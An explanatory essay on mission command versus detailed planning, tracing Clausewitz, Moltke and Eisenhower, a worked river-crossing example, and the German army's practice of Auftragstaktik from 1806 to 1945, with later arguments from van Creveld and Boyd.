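# Mission command versus detailed operational planning in military practice

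## What is the difference between mission command and detailed planning?

In mission command, a military commander states the task, its purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the method. In detailed command, the commander also prescribes the method, and subordinates need permission to depart from it. Armies have argued over the two since the middle of the nineteenth century, when Prussian officers began to develop the practice that Germans from the 1890s called *Auftragstaktik*, command by task and purpose. Most Western armies now promote some version of it. Rosseels, a Belgian major, found in a US Army staff college thesis, *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (2012), that these armies interpret the idea differently but trace it to Field Marshal Helmuth von Moltke, who headed the Prussian General Staff from 1857 to 1888.

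Detailed planning means fixing actions, timings and resources in advance, regardless of who may change them later. The opposite of mission command is detailed command, although people often mistakenly think it is detailed planning. An army can plan an attack to the minute and still allow a captain to abandon his part of the plan when it stops making sense.

### Levels, plans, orders, staffs and reserves

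Soldiers divide war into tactical, operational and strategic levels. Taking a bridge is tactical. Linking a dozen such fights over several weeks to force an enemy army to give up a province is operational, the level at which commanders plan and run campaigns. Deciding whether the province is worth a war is strategic. "Operational" is the newest of the three terms, which makes older books confusing. Military Strategy Magazine points out that the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz often wrote "strategy" where a modern officer would write "operations" or "campaign". Much of what Moltke called strategy also concerns campaigns.

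A plan sets out who will do what, where, when and with which resources to reach a goal. It binds nobody until a commander turns it into an order. A mission order tells a unit what it must achieve and why, but not how. It normally includes the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end state, which guides subordinates when the plan no longer fits the situation. Rosseels adopts the US Army definition of mission command, which describes the commander "using mission orders to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent".

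Commanders of large forces cannot do all this alone, so they have a staff. The British writer Spenser Wilkinson explained the Prussian arrangement in *The Brain of an Army* in the 1890s. Prussia separated a general's administrative and disciplinary work from operations against the enemy. The officers who helped with operations were his "general staff", and they trained for that work in peacetime.

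A reserve is a group of troops that the commander deliberately leaves without a task at the start of a battle. A commander who knew exactly how the battle would go could assign every battalion in advance. Commanders keep a reserve because they don't know this, so they leave part of the plan to be decided later.

### Clausewitz on friction and on plans

The usual explanation of why plans go wrong comes from Clausewitz's *On War*, unfinished at his death in 1831. He used the word "friction" for the accidents, delays, errors and fatigue that separate war on paper from real war. He wrote, "Everything is very simple in War, but the simplest thing is difficult." He compared friction in war to the common mishaps that delay a traveller who expects to cover two more stages on a good road before night. The traveller finds no fresh horses, or bad ones, at the next-to-last station, then meets hills,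 poor roads and darkness, and in the end is glad of miserable lodgings.

An army faces more difficulties than the traveller because so many people take part. A battalion consists of individuals, and even the least important of them can cause a delay. Fog can keep a battery from firing at the right moment or a report from reaching the general. Rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Later in the same work, in *Concluding Remarks, Book 1*, Clausewitz grouped these accidents with danger, physical exertion and the problem of information as "general friction". Information particularly troubled him. He estimated that uncertainty hides three quarters of the things on which action in war depends, a condition soldiers now call the fog of war.

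The military historian Martin van Creveld uses the Waterloo campaign as an example of friction. In June 1815 Napoleon's communications with Marshal Grouchy failed, and Grouchy's corps spent the day of the battle marching back and forth elsewhere. Historians still cannot reconstruct the exact chain of causes. This is typical of friction, which has no single cause that a better planner could have removed beforehand.

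*The Finely Honed Blade*, an article on Clausewitz and the American air force theorist John Boyd, treats approaches to command as ways to lower one's own friction and raise the enemy's. Each approach lowers one kind of friction but raises another. Units that keep to a common timetable are less likely to block each other's roads or walk into their own artillery fire. But when something unforeseen happens to a unit under detailed command, it has to report to somebody with authority and wait for a new order, and friction can delay or distort both messages.

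In *Planning versus Chaos in Clausewitz's On War* (2007), Terence Holmes argued that Clausewitz took planning seriously. He complained that commentators dwell on the chaotic side of the book and neglect how much of it concerns the planned construction of a war. On his reading, Clausewitz taught that our plans must try to predict the enemy's reactions and take them into account, not that those reactions are bound to wreck our plans. Friction makes a plan hard to carry out, which is why Clausewitz wanted commanders of unusual gifts, whose "genius" serves the plan rather than replacing it.

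Some of Holmes's evidence comes from Clausewitz's original German. In one passage, Clausewitz wrote that an activity becomes more planned the longer it lasts, and that a commander's steadfastness gets some of its strength from this. The standard English translation leaves out the direct reference to planning. Christoph Abegglen's *Is Military Genius made or born?* quotes a similar remark, that a general needs great strength of character to carry out the plan despite thousands of diversions.

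Holmes is convincing about what Clausewitz valued. It is less clear that commanders can follow the advice, since a plan that incorporates the enemy's replies is only as good as the guess about those replies. Clausewitz himself warned generals not to expect a precision that friction makes impossible. He also thought that forcing a plan through damages the army, because an iron will "crushes the obstacles, but certainly the machine along with them". So a commander should hold to the plan against distractions but also notice when a distraction is in fact a changed situation. Clausewitz gave no rule for telling the two apart and relied instead on experience and the trained judgement he called tact.

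### What Moltke and Eisenhower said

"No plan survives contact with the enemy" paraphrases a line from Moltke's 1871 essay "On Strategy", which he wrote after directing Prussia's wars against Austria and France. The quotation site WIST gives the passage in Daniel Hughes and Harry Bell's translation. Moltke argued that the result of a battle is the basis for new strategic decisions, and that victory or defeat changes the situation so much that no human acumen can see past the first battle. He thought Napoleon meant this when he boasted of having fought without a campaign plan. Moltke concluded that "no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first contact" with the enemy's main force.

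Moltke's sentence had appeared in English by January 1891. Garson O'Toole (2012), in *There's an old saying*, a post to a mailing list of dialect scholars, found a version in a British service journal from that month. In it, Moltke adds that only "uninitiated civilians" believe a campaign follows an original plan settled in every detail. O'Toole also reproduces the entry in the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which dates the sentence to a General Staff publication of 1880, nine years after the essay. By 1963 the historian Correlli Barnett was using the short form that is now well known.

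The short form leaves out nearly everything that made Moltke's sentence precise. Moltke wrote about plans of operations, which cover whole campaigns, while WIST lists a common variant that applies the saying to any "battle plan". He set the limit at the first encounter with the enemy's main force, but the paraphrase would include even a skirmish. Most importantly, he wrote about certainty, and a plan that loses its certainty at the first battle can still turn out to be right, or right enough to amend. He did not extend the claim to the period before that battle, because his own staff planned the railway movement of the Prussian armies in advance and in detail.

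He held this view for the rest of his life. In a letter of January 1890, which Wilkinson printed, he wrote that the plan of campaign "modifies itself after the first great collision with the enemy", and that success or failure in battle leads to operations nobody originally intended. In the next paragraph he insisted that a general staff "cannot be improvised on the outbreak of war" and that an army must prepare it long beforehand, which suggests he did not think planning was useless.

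The other remark usually quoted on this subject is Dwight Eisenhower's. As president, he told the National Defense Executive Reserve Conference on 14 November 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything"; the Eisenhower Library lists the occasion. He said he had heard the statement long ago in the Army. The version "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable" comes from Richard Nixon's memoir *Six Crises* (1962), according to WIST (2010). In Nixon's account, Eisenhower was talking about preparing for battle.

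Shtar's online post *Plans Are Worthless, But Planning is Everything* includes an extract from 1957 in which Eisenhower reasoned that an emergency is unexpected by definition, so it will not happen the way anybody planned for it. The first step, he said, is therefore to "take all the plans off the top shelf and throw them out the window". But people who have not been planning cannot start again intelligently. Those who have been planning can discard the document and keep their knowledge of the problem.

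Eisenhower's story only loosely supports his claim that planning pays off even when one has planned for the wrong thing. The blog post *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019) relates that Army instructors before the First World War set exercises on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers judged the region irrelevant to American forces and switched to maps of the United States, and a few years later American troops were fighting in Alsace-Lorraine. A single anecdote in which the old exercises happened to match the real war shows the value of having studied the right ground, but it cannot establish his more general claim.

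### One river crossing, two orders

The difference between the two kinds of command is easiest to see in an example. Suppose a battalion of three companies has to cross a river at dawn and take a ridge on the far side. The brigade commander could write a detailed order:

> A Company leaves the wood at 0400 and crosses the road bridge at 0430. B Company crosses at 0500 and C Company at 0530. The guns fire on the far bank from 0415 to 0430, then on the ridge until 0540. The battalion occupies the ridge at 0600. No unit uses another crossing place without brigade's approval.

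Or the commander could write a mission order:

> Hold the ridge by noon, so that the enemy cannot fire on the engineers building the division's heavy bridge this afternoon. Do not go beyond the ridge, because our aircraft will attack anything there. You have twelve assault boats and a platoon of engineers. The guns will fire when you ask. You decide how to cross.

At 0430 A Company reaches the river and finds the bridge destroyed.

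Under the detailed order, the company commander stops and reports. He has no authority to cross elsewhere, and the order does not give the purpose of taking the ridge, so he cannot judge whether arriving late or with a smaller force would still help. B Company comes up behind him on schedule, and the two units jam the road. The guns stop firing on schedule at 0540, with nobody across. Brigade has to learn what happened, work out a new plan and send it down. The new plan may be a good one, because brigade may know, as the company commander cannot, that a neighbouring battalion has just captured a bridge five kilometres downstream.

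Under the mission order, the company commander calls for the boats, sends a patrol to look for a ford and asks the guns to keep firing. The battalion commander hears of this as it happens and turns B Company aside before it reaches the jam. Because they know the purpose, they can also tell when to stop. If the division decides to build its heavy bridge elsewhere, the ridge loses its importance, and a battalion commander who knows why he was going there can see that and question the task.

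Initiative can also cause problems here. Two companies may want the same twelve boats, or a patrol that finds a ford may move into the path of a neighbouring battalion that doesn't know it is there. Mission orders therefore limit freedom where one unit's choice would endanger another, as with the ban on going past the ridge. The boats were available only because a staff officer had thought about the bridge beforehand.

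Real orders have come close to setting only an objective and leaving the method open. Rosseels opens his thesis with one from Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of the German armoured group that attacked through the Ardennes in 1940. Zeitzler demanded that the divisions get completely across the German and Belgian borders and over the river Meuse, and added, "I don't care how you do it." (Rosseels dates the words to 13 May, but a date before the columns left Germany would fit them better.)

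### Three separate questions

Arguments about planning tend to treat three questions as one: how much the planners fix in advance, who may change the plan afterwards, and whether the planners were looking for the best plan or one that is good enough. Answering one does not settle the others.

The length of a plan is a poor guide to how an army commands, because the amount of detail doesn't determine how much freedom subordinates have. Suppose a commander adds two sentences to the detailed order for the crossing: "The purpose is to protect the engineers on the near bank from noon. If the bridge is down, company commanders choose another crossing place and inform battalion." The plan keeps all its detail, including every timing, but the people carrying it out may now depart from it. By contrast, the order "Hold this bank and do not move without my permission" fixes almost nothing in advance,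 yet leaves the subordinate no freedom.

Brigade can rely entirely on the bridge, or it can take time to bring boats forward and scout a ford. To compare the plans, the table gives the hours from the start at 0400 until the battalion holds the ridge. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Bridge stands | Bridge destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge only | 2 hours | 11 hours |
| Bridge, with boats and ford prepared | 3 hours | 6 hours |

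Let *p* be the probability that the bridge stands. The bridge-only plan takes 2*p* + 11(1 − *p*) = 11 − 9*p* hours on average, and the prepared plan takes 3*p* + 6(1 − *p*) = 6 − 3*p*. Bridge-only has the lower average whenever *p* is above 5/6, or about 83%. A staff that is 90% sure that the bridge stands and wants the fastest average crossing will therefore choose the bridge-only plan, which averages 2.9 hours against 3.3 for the prepared plan. This plan is optimized in the sense that it scores best under one model of the situation.

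The battalion, however, has eight hours, until noon. The prepared plan meets that deadline whether or not the bridge stands, while bridge-only misses it one time in ten. Judged by average speed, the prepared plan is only adequate, meaning that it reaches the goal although a faster plan exists. It is also adaptive, because the planners designed it to be revised and kept the means of revising it at hand. If the staff had scored plans by the chance of arriving before noon, the prepared plan would have been optimal. "Optimal" means little without knowing the score and the model behind it, and in war the model is usually the weaker of the two. If the true chance that the bridge stands is 60% rather than 90%, bridge-only takes 5.6 hours on average, against 4.2 for the prepared plan, and misses the deadline four times in ten.

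The bridge-only plan is also tightly coupled, meaning its parts depend on each other so closely that one failure stops the rest. The timing of the guns and the follow-up companies depends on the bridge. An optimizer tends to produce such plans because spare boats and idle hours look like waste whenever the bridge survives.

Freedom to change the plan does not make up for a lack of spare equipment or knowledge of other routes. A captain who may cross a river wherever he likes, but has no boats and knows of no ford, can do little more than one who must wait for permission. The crossing may also be delayed all morning even if brigade has stocked boats for this emergency, because only the brigade commander may release them and nobody can reach him.

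## How did the German army adopt mission command, and how far did it practise it?

Robert Citino treats Auftragstaktik as an unbroken tradition from the seventeenth century to the end of the Second World War. Two scholars writing in German disagree with him. Stephan Leistenschneider dated the idea to the later nineteenth century and found that officers argued over it into the twentieth. Marco Sigg studied how commanders behaved between 1869 and 1945 and found that junior officers practised it surprisingly little. Neither study has appeared in English, but David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, an article for the Australian Army, sets out both sets of findings.

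### From Jena to the order of 1858

In October 1806 Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in the battles of Jena and Auerstedt. The German officer Sonnenberger (2015), in *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik*, quotes Citino's account of Jena, in which Marshal Ney arrived and pushed his corps into the French attack without orders. His leading units got ahead of the troops on either side and were in some danger until those troops fought their way forward to join them. Meanwhile, a Prussian division halted in front of a village and formed its line as if on parade, within range of the French skirmishers, who fought in loose order ahead of the main body.

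The defeat gave Prussian reformers their chance. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who headed the commission that reorganised the army from 1807, helped to create a permanent general staff and oversaw the army's division into corps and divisions that could operate separately. Schuurman (2019) adds in *A Game of Contexts* that an instruction of 1808, inspired by Scharnhorst, created special skirmishers and let their officers decide how to train them. The drill regulations of 1812 said that a skirmisher was mostly on his own and needed judgement and cunning.

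Historians dispute how much the reformers contributed to Auftragstaktik. Sonnenberger credits them with an ethos that encouraged officers to act independently. Leistenschneider accepts that their work was a starting point but denies that it led directly to Auftragstaktik. Schuurman calls what Scharnhorst left behind a "proto-concept". The infantry regulations of 1847 support Leistenschneider's view. They were a hundred pages longer than those of 1812, and the additions were mostly mechanical drill. The old chapter on skirmishing stayed in force, so the rules still allowed independence only to skirmishers. Officers may have kept a wider tradition of independence alive in those decades, but the regulations did not support it.

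Leistenschneider's own starting point is 1858, when Prince William, the future emperor, became regent for his sick brother and put Albrecht von Roon in charge of reorganising the army. In his Cabinet Order of 16 December 1858, William argued that a superior who steps in too soon takes away a subordinate's love of the service and prevents him from learning independence. The superior also harms himself, because he goes on doing his previous job when he should be preparing for a higher one. Generals had a duty "to vigorously oppose this evil". Officers later called the order the Magna Charta of Independence, although it was about training and careers.

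Prince Friedrich Karl, Roon's former pupil, applied the order in the corps he commanded. He wrote that Prussian officers had developed an unusual sense of independence from their superiors, and described a general who rebuked a staff officer for calmly carrying out an order. The general told the officer that the king had made him a staff officer so that he would know when to disobey. Friedrich Karl was hardly a neutral witness to his own corps. Schuurman also notes that the historian Dierk Walter rejects the idea of a sharp break around 1860.

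### Initiative in the wars of 1864 to 1871

New weapons and railways made it harder for commanders to direct their troops in detail. Breech-loading rifles fired faster and further than Napoleonic muskets, and troops who advanced in close columns died in large numbers. Once they spread out, their colonels could no longer see or direct them. Railways dispersed whole armies, because no single line could carry everyone and the corps had to travel separately before they fought together. In his *Instructions for Large Unit Commanders* of 1869, Moltke told senior officers to order no more than was absolutely necessary and to leave the details to the next level down.

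The army's favourite example came from the war against Austria in 1866. Before the battle of Königgrätz on 3 July, Moltke decided that one Prussian army would pin the Austrians in front while another struck their right flank. A letter from royal headquarters allowed General Albert von Bonin, whose corps belonged to the flanking army, to advance before his army commander's orders arrived. Bonin waited for them anyway, and his vanguard did not set off until half past nine.

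Constantin von Alvensleben, a general in the 1st Guards Division, disobeyed his immediate superior by advancing, but the advance served Moltke's plan for the whole battle. He had just received an order to take up a defensive position and go no further when a neighbouring division, close to defeat in a wood called the Swiepwald, asked for help. He marched without waiting for permission, and his troops relieved the crisis around noon. William, by then king, gave him Prussia's highest award for bravery.

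Karl Friedrich von Steinmetz did the opposite in the war against France. In August 1870 he commanded the First Army, with orders to go around the French flank while the Second Army held them in front. Instead, he marched straight at them at Spicheren, across roads that Moltke had reserved for the Second Army. The Prussians won but lost twice as many men as the French, and Steinmetz had ruined Moltke's chance to surround the enemy near the border. Moltke responded by allowing only royal headquarters to assign roads. Twelve days after Spicheren, at Gravelotte, Steinmetz attacked frontally before the decisive flank attack had begun. Sonnenberger calls the result an unnecessary slaughter of the First Army, but concedes that some of Moltke's orders to Steinmetz between the two battles were very ambiguous.

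In its published case studies, the General Staff did not pass judgement on Steinmetz. It even praised Friedrich Karl for his 1864 attack on the Danish town of Missunde, which Moltke had thought very unlikely to succeed and which failed with nearly 200 casualties. Sonnenberger argues that the staff wanted officers to act without fear of being judged in hindsight. The case studies are therefore good evidence of what the staff wanted to encourage, but not of how often initiative succeeded.

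Accounts disagree about how well junior officers acted on their own initiative. Stahel, following Leistenschneider, says that young officers showed unprecedented initiative and sometimes made up for their generals' mistakes. Nelsen (1987), an American officer whose article *Auftragstaktik* is generally admiring, says that captains and lieutenants had not been trained to make independent decisions and that the results were often disastrous. Alfred von Schlieffen, later chief of the General Staff, looked back with shock at the "unauthorized action" of lower commanders in 1870. Sonnenberger infers that the training worked, because units kept attacking after most of their officers had fallen, but those soldiers may have been showing discipline more than initiative. Practice also varied between headquarters. Some commanders suppressed their subordinates' attempts at independence, while August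 von Goeben complained on the eve of Gravelotte that he had to keep telling his generals to act for themselves.

### The quarrel over normal tactics

After 1871 the army argued for decades about the lessons of these battles. One party, the "normal tacticians", wanted standard formations and procedures that would bind every unit. Its leading writers were Wilhelm von Scherff and Albrecht von Boguslawski. They held that an infantry attack succeeded when it brought enough men and rifles to bear on one place at one time. Modern fire already scattered units, and they argued that giving each captain discretion would scatter them further. One of them wrote that even the cleverest commanders would achieve little if troops had no settled formations and nobody firmly regulated their fire. They concluded that training had to be uniform throughout the army, with individual judgement confined to what the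 rules left open.

Sigismund von Schlichting led the other side. *The Auftragstaktik Problem*, an online account of German command before 1914, explains that he considered command by task an unavoidable consequence of modern combat. Firing lines had grown so thin that a company's officers could hardly control their own men, and detailed orders from further back would not change this. He favoured giving each unit a clearly defined task and training its leader to carry it out.

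Both sides recognised that fire disperses troops. The normal tacticians thought drill could hold a dispersed unit together, while Schlichting thought only the judgement of the men on the spot could. Stahel considers the normal tacticians' worry reasonable, and Steinmetz had shown what could go wrong. Schlichting did not want unlimited freedom either. He and his ally Wilhelm von Blume warned against making independence an absolute law, since some situations require a commander to control his subordinates closely.

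The name *Auftragstaktik* also came from this argument. Schuurman reports that Boguslawski probably coined it in 1892 as a disparaging contrast to the normal tactics he preferred. According to Rickard in the *Canadian Army Journal*, Germans more often spoke of the "independence of subordinate leaders". The Russian general Karl Woide used that phrase as the title of a book published in German in 1895. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing* (2023) calls it the first book devoted entirely to the concept.

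By then the regulations reflected Schlichting's views. The infantry drill regulations of 1888 separated drill for battle from drill for parades. They required a battalion commander to fight by giving missions to his companies and to overrule a platoon directly only when an obvious mistake threatened to send the fight in the wrong direction. In the foreword, the new emperor, William II, threatened to retire officers who restricted the freedom that the regulations deliberately allowed, which suggests that some officers still disagreed with the approach. Officers were to be punished for breaking the rules of drill but taught if they misunderstood the section on battle.

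The dispute continued until the Germans had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, after which the regulations of 1906 confirmed the principle. They not only allowed but obliged a subordinate to change or disobey an order if events had made it obsolete or its author could not properly direct what was happening. He had to report what he had done, and he bore full responsibility for it. The same passage warned officers against arbitrary decisions and against substituting a know-it-all manner for obedience, but it left them to judge whether their own departures from orders were justified.

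### How the army taught officers to use their freedom

A commander can leave decisions to a subordinate more safely if he can guess what the subordinate will do. Leistenschneider wrote that mission command required "a certain homogeneity of thinking" among German commanders. The more freedom an officer had in choosing his methods, the more closely his view of war had to resemble that of his superiors and neighbouring commanders.

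Some of this came from schooling. Jörg Muth, who compared officer education in Germany and the United States, argued that historians had overlooked the link between Auftragstaktik and the reform of officer training. The army needed young men who would think for themselves and take responsibility, and it tried to stamp out the brutal hazing common in its cadet schools. Nelsen writes that instructors later discussed exercises without an approved solution to compare with a student's answer. Instead, they asked what he had considered, and whether his decision followed from it and had a reasonable chance of working. They avoided humiliating him in public because they thought an officer without self-confidence would not take responsibility.

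War games gave officers practice. In 1812 the Prussian king had introduced one invented by Georg Leopold von Reiswitz, in which two teams in separate rooms sent written orders to an umpire. It did not catch on at first, but interest grew after the victories of 1864 to 1871. A bibliography that Schuurman cites lists no German publications on war games from the 1850s and 31 from the 1870s.

The revived war games came in two forms. Jakob Meckel, a veteran of the war with France, tried to make the dice results more realistic. In his game of 1875, an infantry platoon that fired for two and a half minutes at cavalry 400 to 500 metres away could score from 5 to 120 hits. The umpire chose one of five columns based on the conditions, and the dice then determined the number of hits. Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a senior staff officer, dropped dice and tables in 1876. His umpire decided the result of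 each fight from experience and defended his decisions afterwards.

Verdy's sample war game shows how closely such games matched command by task. A small force of two infantry battalions, two cavalry squadrons and an artillery battery has to protect its division's left flank south of Leipzig and find out what the enemy is doing in a nearby town, and the players decide how. At each step Verdy discusses what a commander did and what he ought to have done. Officers played these games alongside staff rides, in which they moved imaginary troops over real countryside. Schuurman shows that the games and the command method developed together and suited each other, but not how much playing improved the way officers fought.

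The army's 1906 regulations also required all leaders to remember that inaction and neglect weigh more heavily than a mistake in the choice of means. The manuals of 1921 and 1933 repeated this rule almost word for word. Nelsen explains that every situation was unique and information was always poor, so nobody could find a perfect answer, and a decent plan carried out at once was better than a superb one carried out much later. The rule protected officers who tried something sensible and failed. It also favoured action whenever an officer was in doubt, which usually meant attacking, because the army prized the offensive.

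### From the trenches to the manual of 1933

During the First World War, the German army practised mission command less in attack and more in defence. Once the western front had settled into trenches, an attack depended on precise artillery timetables, which left infantry officers little to decide. Colonel Fritz von Lossberg calculated that in battle a message took eight to ten hours to travel between the front line and a divisional headquarters. In the winter of 1916–17 the army adopted a new defensive doctrine that let a frontline battalion commander withdraw from the outpost zone or counterattack without asking permission. He also took command of reinforcements, even if their own commander outranked him.

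Sonnenberger takes this as proof that the spirit of initiative survived trench warfare. Stahel cites a study by Tony Cowan which suggests that trench warfare weakened the practice of mission command from 1917 onwards. Doctrine shows only what headquarters wanted, so it cannot be used to refute Cowan. Nelsen adds that heavy losses had brought in many poorly trained reserve officers, and that commanders had responded with increasingly detailed orders.

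The best-known statement of the German approach is *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), the army manual of 1933. It does not contain the word Auftragstaktik, as Rickard points out, and much of what it says on the subject comes from 1906. Under the manual, a mission designates the objective, and the subordinate must not lose sight of it. If events overtake the mission, his new decision must account for them and fit the wider operation. A leader should give subordinates freedom of action as long as this does not endanger his own intent, but he must not leave them decisions that are his own responsibility. Because modern fire had emptied the battlefield of visible formations, the manual called for even the individual soldier to think and act independently.

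Some passages in *Truppenführung* were new or restored. It brought back the old warning about arbitrary decisions, which the manual of 1921 had dropped. Anyone who changed a mission or failed to carry it out now had to report this, a duty that Sonnenberger connects with the spread of radio. *Truppenführung* also included a caution that a mission containing several tasks easily distracts from the essential one. Sonnenberger suspects that orders had grown long and restrictive during the peacetime years, when the small German army trained its leaders to plan two levels above their own posts.

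### Generals who disobeyed in 1940 and 1941

The German invasion of France in May 1940 tested the limits of this freedom. General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps crossed the river Meuse on the fourth day. On 14 May he drove west without the approval of his superior, Ewald von Kleist, although his bridgehead was not yet secure. The next day Kleist ordered a halt so that the infantry could catch up, and Guderian ignored him. When Kleist confronted him on 17 May, Guderian asked to be relieved of his command. Kleist agreed, but had to reinstate him within hours. Guderian's new orders allowed him to send forward only strong reconnaissance units and required him to keep his command post where it was. He left the post in place but led the advance from the front, connected to the post by cable so that German signals intelligence would not notice that he had left it.

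Erwin Rommel, who commanded an armoured division on Guderian's flank, received orders on 14 May to strengthen his own bridgehead over the Meuse. He attacked instead and drove a narrow corridor 120 kilometres into the French rear while out of contact with his superiors.

Both men succeeded, and admirers of Auftragstaktik often cite such exploits, but Guderian's case does not fit the method's own rules. In Sonnenberger's version, taken from today's German army, a subordinate may depart from his mission if the situation has changed fundamentally and he cannot reach his superior in time. Guderian had reached his superior and disagreed with the answer. Kleist may well have been wrong to stop him, but Guderian was overriding Kleist's intent and used the cable to conceal it. Stahel writes that senior officers often justified doing as they pleased by claiming to follow their orders "to destroy the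 enemy", and he gives the panzer generals of 1940 and 1941 as the best-known examples.

Hitler withdrew this tolerance in the winter of 1941, when the Red Army was pushing the Germans back. On 16 December he forbade any retreat on pain of court martial. Guderian, who now led an army, told his superiors that he would file the order and not pass it on. He lost his command on 26 December. Erich Hoepner, another armoured commander, pulled his forces back in defiance of the order, and Hitler expelled him from the armed forces. Both generals were objecting to losing their troops for no purpose, not resisting the regime.

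Hans von Sponeck arguably followed the manual more closely than Guderian did. In December 1941 he was holding the Kerch peninsula, at the eastern end of Crimea, with one division against Soviet landings, and his superior Erich von Manstein twice refused him permission to withdraw. On 29 December the Soviets landed four more divisions behind him. Sponeck reported that he was pulling back and did so before Manstein's order to stop could reach him. Manstein suspected Sponeck of cutting the radio link on purpose, but Sponeck's operations officer blamed the weather and a lack of equipment. A court under Hermann Göring sentenced Sponeck to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, but Heinrich Himmler had him killed in 1944.

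In 1940 Guderian got his corps back within hours. Sponeck had asked permission first, faced a situation that really had changed, and reported his decision. Politics had a good deal to do with how Sponeck was treated, but the contrast supports Sonnenberger's complaint that in practice people judged disobedience by its result.

### What Sigg found

Exploits like these cannot show how officers normally behaved. To find the normal pattern for the Second World War, Sigg examined three German divisions in detail and found that independent action was the exception at the tactical level. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army gave officers a target: "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." This target does not measure what officers did, but it agrees with Sigg's findings.

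Sigg traced the scarcity partly to radio. Between the wars, German officers had debated whether better communications would reduce the need for independence, since the method existed to cope with commanders being out of contact. In the divisions he studied, commanders who had radios and led from the front could direct their subordinates closely, so a battalion commander had less reason to guess what his superior wanted.

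This finding has two limits. The divisions Sigg studied were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, and officers may have had more freedom during the advances of the earlier years. He also counted independent action as Auftragstaktik only if it was taken without first consulting a superior. This excludes a captain who chose his own way of carrying out an assigned mission, although that is mission command in the ordinary sense. Officers could therefore have had a good deal of everyday freedom despite the low figures for deviation. Sonnenberger gives examples from the lower ranks, including a sergeant in the Caucasus in 1942 who left his task of guarding a flank to attack the Soviet position from behind, but these examples do not show how common such behaviour was. Ångström (2025), in *Det alla officerare borde känna till om uppdragstaktik*, a review of the Swedish edition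 of Sigg's book, concludes that nobody knows how widely the German forces of the 1930s and 1940s used the method.

Sigg found that senior commanders, by contrast, insisted on their freedom of action even when it contradicted the intent of their orders. He blamed ambition, rivalry, resentment of superiors and a habit of overrating what an attack could achieve, which appeared in every operation he studied. He suggested that a "cavalry" or "tank mentality" might explain this. Stahel, who wrote a book about four panzer generals, thinks this explanation is broadly right for the armoured troops but too narrow, because most German generals came from other branches. He describes an aggressive culture throughout the army, in which generals competed for resources, promotions and medals.

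Citino's claim of an unbroken tradition therefore fits senior commanders better than junior officers. From Friedrich Karl at Missunde through Steinmetz to Guderian, senior commanders repeatedly attacked on their own authority, whatever the regulations said. Junior officers' freedom to act varied much more. The rules of 1847 gave most of them almost no discretion and those of 1888 gave them a great deal, but in the Second World War the junior officers Sigg studied seldom acted without consulting a superior. Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik.

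The army also lost officers because of its style of command, since leaders who decide on the spot have to be where the fighting is. Five weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941, the 20th Panzer Division reported that its infantry brigades had lost half their officers. Sigg could not separate the effect of Auftragstaktik from that of the army's wider taste for risk and for leading from the front, so he did not blame it alone. But Auftragstaktik depended on long training and on officers who knew how their superiors thought, and in a long war the army lost such officers faster than it could train them.

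## Why might delegation work better than detailed orders, and has anyone measured it?

German officers defended Auftragstaktik by arguing that the man on the spot knows more than his superior and knows it sooner. Both claims depend on how messages move through an army. As in the river crossing, a commander who needs permission has to wait for his report to go up and an order to come back while the enemy keeps moving. Lossberg's figure for a message between the front and a divisional headquarters was eight to ten hours, so the reply could arrive most of a day after the event.

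Radio delivers orders faster, but it did not reduce the time headquarters needs to prepare them. Air forces fight from an air tasking order, a document that assigns aircraft to targets for a set period. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command* reports that producing one took 24 hours in the Vietnam War but 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and the Kosovo war of 1999. Better sensors had given staffs more material to sort, and high headquarters slowed the units below them to match their own pace. Other differences between the wars may explain part of the increase, but faster communications clearly did not shorten the cycle.

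Reports also lose detail on the way up. A brigade might have three battalions, each with three companies of three platoons. If every headquarters sends its superior one page, the brigade commander reads three pages about 27 platoons, or a ninth of a page for each. He needs summaries because he could not read 27 full reports and still run a battle, but they will probably leave out a lieutenant's doubt about whether a field can support a tank.

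A subordinate who can decide for himself avoids the delay of waiting for new orders and uses what he knows. His superior accepts that the subordinate may misunderstand the purpose of his orders, or do something sensible for his own unit that harms the one next to it.

### Van Creveld and Boyd on uncertainty

Van Creveld's *Command in War* (1985) argues that an organization with less information than its task requires must increase its capacity to gather and process information, rearrange itself and the task so that it needs less, or accept worse performance. An army does the first when it buys sensors and enlarges its staffs. It does the second when it gives a division its own guns, engineers and supplies, tells it what to achieve, and lets it fight without constant instructions. Van Creveld thought self-contained forces of this kind had generally done better, whatever the technology of the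 day. One reason is that a larger headquarters asks for more reports, which its subordinates have to write.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits him with dividing command into three kinds: by direction, by planning and by influence. A commander who directs tells his troops what to do during the fight, and one who plans tells them beforehand. Both need to know a great deal. Command by influence, which is close to mission command, requires less knowledge from the commander and more judgement from his subordinates.

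A commander who delegates still has to notice when something is going wrong. Van Creveld used "directed telescope" for a commander's means of checking on one part of the battle without waiting for the usual reports. Napoleon sent trusted officers to do this. *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, on the blog Slightly East of New, claims that mission command cannot work without a directed telescope. The claim is plausible, since the alternative is to demand reports from everybody, but a commander who can see a battalion's problem is tempted to solve it himself, as Sigg's commanders with radios seem to have done.

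John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, made a different argument for delegation. He described fighting as a cycle, known as the OODA loop, in which each side observes, orients itself (makes sense of what it has observed), decides and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster changes the situation before its opponent has responded to the previous change. Suppose a defender takes six hours to learn of an attack, decide what to do and move his reserve, while the attacker can change direction every two hours. By the time the reserve arrives, the attacker may have changed direction three times. Armchair General quotes Boyd as saying that a faster tempo lets you "fold your adversary back inside himself", so that he can no longer keep up with events.

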